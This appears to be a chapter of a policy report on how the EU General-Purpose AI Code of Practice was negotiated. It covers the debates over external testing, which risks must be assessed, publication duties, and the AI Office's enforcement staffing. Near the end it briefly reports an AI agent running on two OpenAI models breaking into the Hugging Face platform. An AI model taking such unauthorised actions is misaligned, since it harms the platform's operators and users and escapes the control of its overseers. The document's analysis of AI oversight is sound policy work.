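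### Parliament's early requests

Before the second draft appeared, Parliament's working group on the implementation of the AI Act asked for stricter external testing. Its co-chair, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act. On 12 December 2024 he told a parliamentary committee that the group wanted providers to have "an assessment of systemic risks and their mitigation by an independent expert", according to Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*.

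As reported, the request had no exceptions and covered safeguards as well as risks. In the hacking example, the expert would have judged the provider's whole case for release, including its claim that the filter cuts the score to 10 per cent. The Chairs published the second draft a week later, and its duty applied only under certain conditions. They probably had no time to act on the request.

On 17 February 2025, Benifei reported "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data in the second draft, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*.

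### Two views of the third draft

Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the third draft as a whole but welcomed its tighter rule on external assessment and a mechanism for sharing information before a model's release. She thought the mechanism would help to find risks if the Chairs made it "more robust". She probably meant Measure II.9.2, the early report described as premature in the paper apparently written by Microsoft.

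Marcus complained more broadly that the draft mostly repeated what companies already did or had promised under international agreements. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore expected it to be a "useful compliance tool" that would do little to raise standards. The Frontier Model Forum had reportedly said something similar about industry practice in February. If both were right, companies had less reason to call the rules unworkable and campaigners could expect less from them.

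She also argued that testing, monitoring and transparency would take only a small fraction of the computing needed to train such a model. She gave no figures, but the claim is plausible for the largest models. However, a large computing budget cannot fix the delays and shortage of safety staff that companies complained about.

WITNESS read the same draft very differently. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, it recalls complaining in March of "a retreat from default third-party evaluation". The wording of the drafts supports Marcus's reading, though WITNESS may have been comparing the third draft with the first or objecting to the new exemption for "sufficiently safe" models.

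### The negotiators' letter of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups. The eighth, the former Spanish minister Carme Artigas, had represented the member states. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) wrote mainly about the list of risks and did not mention external testing or the Model Report.

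According to Fortune, the first two drafts treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. They also covered threats to democracy, first as disinformation and then as large-scale manipulation. In the third draft, the Chairs moved risks to democratic processes and fundamental rights to a list "for potential consideration", so providers could choose whether to assess them.

The negotiators called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and said they had never intended it. They asked Virkkunen to make sure the Code covered these risks and to reject it if it did not.

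The negotiators argued that the Chairs had confused two steps in the Act. In the first, a model is classified as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. In the second, the provider assesses the model's risks, which under the Act's definition include effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The negotiators thought the Chairs had used the capability test from the first step to shorten the list of risks in the second.

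The definition names fundamental rights, but it also describes a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. A provider could argue that discrimination is not specific to the most capable models because it also occurs with much weaker ones. The Chairs' reading was therefore possible, although it left little room for a category of harm that the definition explicitly includes.

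Benifei and other former negotiators met the AI Office on the day they sent the letter, and he left optimistic that the Chairs would reverse the change. He thought pressure from the United States might have contributed to the change. Schaake, one of the Chairs, responded politely to the letter and said the drafters would continue to talk to everyone involved. Benifei was still dissatisfied in late April, when he asked the Commission to revise the draft substantially (Szczepanski, 2025, *Brando Benifei believes that the Commission is not respecting the legislator's wishes*).

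### What the list of risks meant for testing and reporting

In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Virkkunen published by the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, sixteen organisations and individuals objected that the third draft also made it optional to assess risks from child sexual abuse material and from intimate images shared without consent. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, The Future Society, the children's rights group 5Rights and the think tank Pour Demain.

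Critics argued that a provider able to choose which risks to identify could also choose what outsiders examined. External assessment under Measure II.11.1 covered only the systemic risks the provider had identified. If the provider left out a risk, nobody had to test for it, and the provider could also decline to share information about it with companies building on its model.

Suppose hundreds of recruitment tools use the model in the hacking example, and it also gives lower ratings to job applicants with foreign-sounding names. The AI Office would learn of this from the Model Report under some versions of the code but not others.

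| Version | Status of large-scale discrimination | Does the provider have to test for it and report the results? |
|---|---|---|
| First and second drafts | Listed as a systemic risk | Yes |
| Third draft | Listed for potential consideration | Only if the provider selects it |
| Final text | Among the types of risk to consider | Only if the provider identifies it as a systemic risk of its model |

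The Ada Lovelace Institute could both welcome the rule on external assessment and sign this letter because the March 2025 draft made external assessment harder to avoid but applied it to fewer risks.

One argument for the change was that many companies already used safety frameworks like the one in the draft, so a Code that followed them would be easy to comply with. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks the Chairs cited meaningfully addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that a Code modelled on those frameworks would repeat their omissions.

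Another argument was that harms to fundamental rights arise in finished products, so the companies that make the products should test for them. This has some merit, because whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends partly on its instructions and the data the recruiter gives it, and testing the model alone may miss the problem or exaggerate it. But the danger from hacking also depends on the tools that criminals build, and nobody proposed making hacking tests optional for that reason. The signatories pointed out that the Act requires providers to assess systemic risks whatever duties others have.

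Measurement is a harder problem for their side. To show that testing was practical, they cited a list of hazards by MLCommons, an engineering consortium. The list helps a provider decide what to look for, but not how much unequal treatment is too much. The provider in the example can set a limit of 50 per cent on its hacking exercises, but a comparable limit for discrimination would be much more contentious. That is a reason to report discrimination results without a pass mark, which the second draft would have allowed.

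The final text restored part of what the letters asked for. Providers must always assess four risks, which *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other risks, including discrimination, they must follow a set process to decide whether the model poses a systemic risk. The provider still makes the first judgement, but considering these other risks is no longer optional.

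### The call for mandatory third-party testing

The clearest demand for external testing came on 25 June 2025, in an open letter to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. More than 40 people and organisations signed it, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, apparently signed it too, according to ALLAI's *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks on GPAI Code*.

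CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, by a civil society project on digital policy, sets out their three demands:

- mandatory third-party testing for models with systemic risk;
- regular updates to the Code, with an emergency procedure for large and imminent threats;
- 100 staff for the Commission's AI Safety unit and 200 for the AI Office as a whole.

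The signatories wanted external testing because a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to test it less rigorously. External testers, who aren't under the same pressure, could check whether the safeguards work. In the hacking example, the provider's own testers might have matched the consultancy's score with more time, but the people who set the release date also set the testers' schedule.

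External testing reduces this pressure but does not remove it. The provider decides when to hire the consultancy and pays for its work, so a hurried release can shorten an external test too. The guideline of 20 business days for testing was therefore almost as important to the signatories' aim as the duty itself.

They also claimed that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing" around releases, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. Neither CAIDP nor CADE gives examples. If the claim is right, it weakens the argument that the Code could rely on voluntary practice, since companies can cut back on voluntary testing when competition increases.

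The March draft already made external assessment the default, so the signatories were partly asking the Chairs to resist the industry's requests to make it voluntary. As reported, their demand allowed neither of the final text's two exceptions.

The signatories also argued that weak rules would shift the work of compliance to start-ups and small firms. If the provider had not looked for discrimination, a small company selling one of the recruitment tools would have to do it, with less money and less knowledge of the model. This argument is stronger for discrimination than for biological weapons, which few small firms would be expected to test for.

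Five days later, Nemitz and Oueslati addressed the companies' main source of leverage, the threat not to sign. They argued that some people in the EU judged the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which let those companies demand weaker rules in return. They said the Commission could instead approve the Code for general use without any signatures, possibly in a stricter version. The Code's measures would then become the official way of judging compliance. They added that American courts might treat a company's failure to follow the Code as negligence. That is speculative, and they cited no case in which a court had used a voluntary European document this way.

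### The dispute over publication in July 2025

On 3 July the Commission and the Chairs presented the main changes in the final text at an online meeting. According to participants, officials said they had deleted the provisions on public transparency because these had no legal basis in the AI Act. Ten organisations and individuals objected in a letter the next day, reproduced in the European Writers' Council's *EWC and European Human and Civil Rights Organisations urge Commissioner Virkkunen* (2025). The signatories included the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, the French AI safety centre CeSIA, The Future Society and Pour Demain. Six of the ten had also signed the spring letter about fundamental rights.

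They asked the Chairs to restore the previous rule on publishing Frameworks and Model Reports, "whether draft 2 or draft 3". They may have been willing to accept even the third draft's conditional duty because they feared getting no publication duty at all.

Some of their legal arguments were weak. They relied on Article 95 of the Act, which covers voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems, but this Code falls under Article 56. They also cited a general right to information in the EU treaties, but that right comes from an article on consumer protection that does not specify which documents a company must publish.

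Their proportionality argument was better. Under Article 56, a code should cover measures for assessing and managing systemic risks, in proportion to those risks. They argued that publication serves that purpose because outsiders can find flaws in a provider's tests and prepare defences against the remaining dangers. It would take little extra work, since the provider has already written the documents for the AI Office. And no lighter measure would work as well, except perhaps giving the documents to anyone who asked, which would have much the same effect because people could share what they received.

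The signatories did not discuss the risk of exposing trade secrets or ways to bypass a filter, although the redactions allowed in the second draft would have dealt with most of that risk.

The text published on 10 July did contain a publication duty, Measure 10.2, which requires summaries where necessary. It is unclear whether the Chairs restored this duty after the protest letter or had only ever meant to delete the duty to publish fuller documents. Either way, the final text requires much less publication than the second draft did, but the duty was not deleted completely.

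On 9 July, a cross-party group of members of parliament took up the complaint in written questions to the Commission. They criticised the "last-minute removal" of public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risks (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). The group included Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, all of whom except McNamara had also signed the March letter.

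According to Andrews, members of parliament asked the Commission how it had respected due process when Parliament "was not consulted" on the changes, although most providers had reportedly seen the full text. This fits Nemitz and Oueslati's claim about privileged access, but "reportedly" suggests that the members were also relying on other people's accounts. The reported passages do not mention external testing, which was still in the text.

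### Verdicts on the final text

By July, European companies were asking for a two-year pause, and any complaint about the Code could help them argue that it was not ready. In 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), campaigners repeated the charge that industry had heavily influenced the Code but opposed any delay to the Act. Hours before publication, Caroli and Uuk called the Code "substantially weakened" but urged the Commission to go ahead with the rules. Caroli had advised Benifei in Parliament for ten years, so her view may also reflect the negotiators' concerns.

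Benifei's public position changed quickly after publication. He said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code, and that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He and McNamara, as co-chairs of the working group, then called the text a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they urged every provider to sign and said that the result would depend on the AI Office's supervision.

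This does not necessarily contradict their questions of 9 July, since they could dislike a late change and still prefer the finished Code to a pause. Voss was less conciliatory, writing that the group still thought the Code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty.

WITNESS called the final text "more balanced" than the drafts and welcomed its broader approach to risk. It regretted that the Code lacked a more robust requirement for third-party evaluation, but praised it for requiring regular independent red-teaming (adversarial testing) and third-party audits. That praise overstates what the Code requires, because Appendix 3.5 covers only model evaluations and does not require an outside audit. The regret is easier to justify. WITNESS argued that accountability "should never solely rely on internal expertise or self-assessment", which applies to the provider in the hacking example.

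Some safety researchers were more positive about the technical content. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk called the appendices' lists of dangerous abilities and tendencies "pretty state-of-the-art". Such lists help evaluators decide what to test but don't determine how much a provider reports.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported complaints that American companies had privileged access to the drafting process. It also reported that some critics praised the process for its openness but found it too fast and too technical to follow. It proposed that the AI Office and the Code's drafters publish a report on the process, including which meetings should be open or closed. Such a report could show which arguments influenced the Chairs' decisions on external testing and publication.

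### From the text to enforcement

Since 2025 the same groups have argued more about whether the Commission will enforce the rules than about their wording. Lagodinsky did complain to the European Ombudsman about the text, but over energy data. The Commission replied that it could judge the Code only as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If that is right, someone who thinks the rules on external testing or publication fall short of the Act cannot ask the Commission to correct just those rules. The Ombudswoman asked the Commission to explain this position and to say how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity, the step that Nemitz and Oueslati had recommended.

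In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen. They asked the Commission to use the powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the system's credibility depended on penalties (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". She wanted regulators to focus on the few providers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

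Bengio, one of the Code's authors, signed what appears to be the same letter, along with Russell and several members of parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre whose director also signed. The letter asked the Commission to enforce the law behind the Code.

The signatories had a recent example in an agent running on two OpenAI models, which the public had learned days earlier had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. For the AI Office, the break-in made the results of hacking tests a practical security concern as well as a reporting matter.

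The signatories of the June 2025 letter wanted 100 staff for the AI Safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 staff for the unit that evaluates models, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) gives 38 for the new enforcement team, probably the same people. If the signatories meant the same unit, it has little more than a third of the staff they wanted. Pour Demain has since recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

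The size of the AI Office's staff matters because the final text relies heavily on the office to question what providers submit. If ten companies each submitted a Model Report with 40 evaluations, the office would receive 400 evaluations and at least 2,000 sample runs. A team of 36 could read them, at about 11 evaluations per person, but could probably repeat only a few. The team would also have to judge providers' claims that a model is similarly safe, that no qualified evaluator was available or that publication was unnecessary.

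*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics were still complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same month, members of the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two co-chairs. Her organisation had signed the spring 2025 letter on fundamental rights, and she can now formally raise such complaints with the AI Office.
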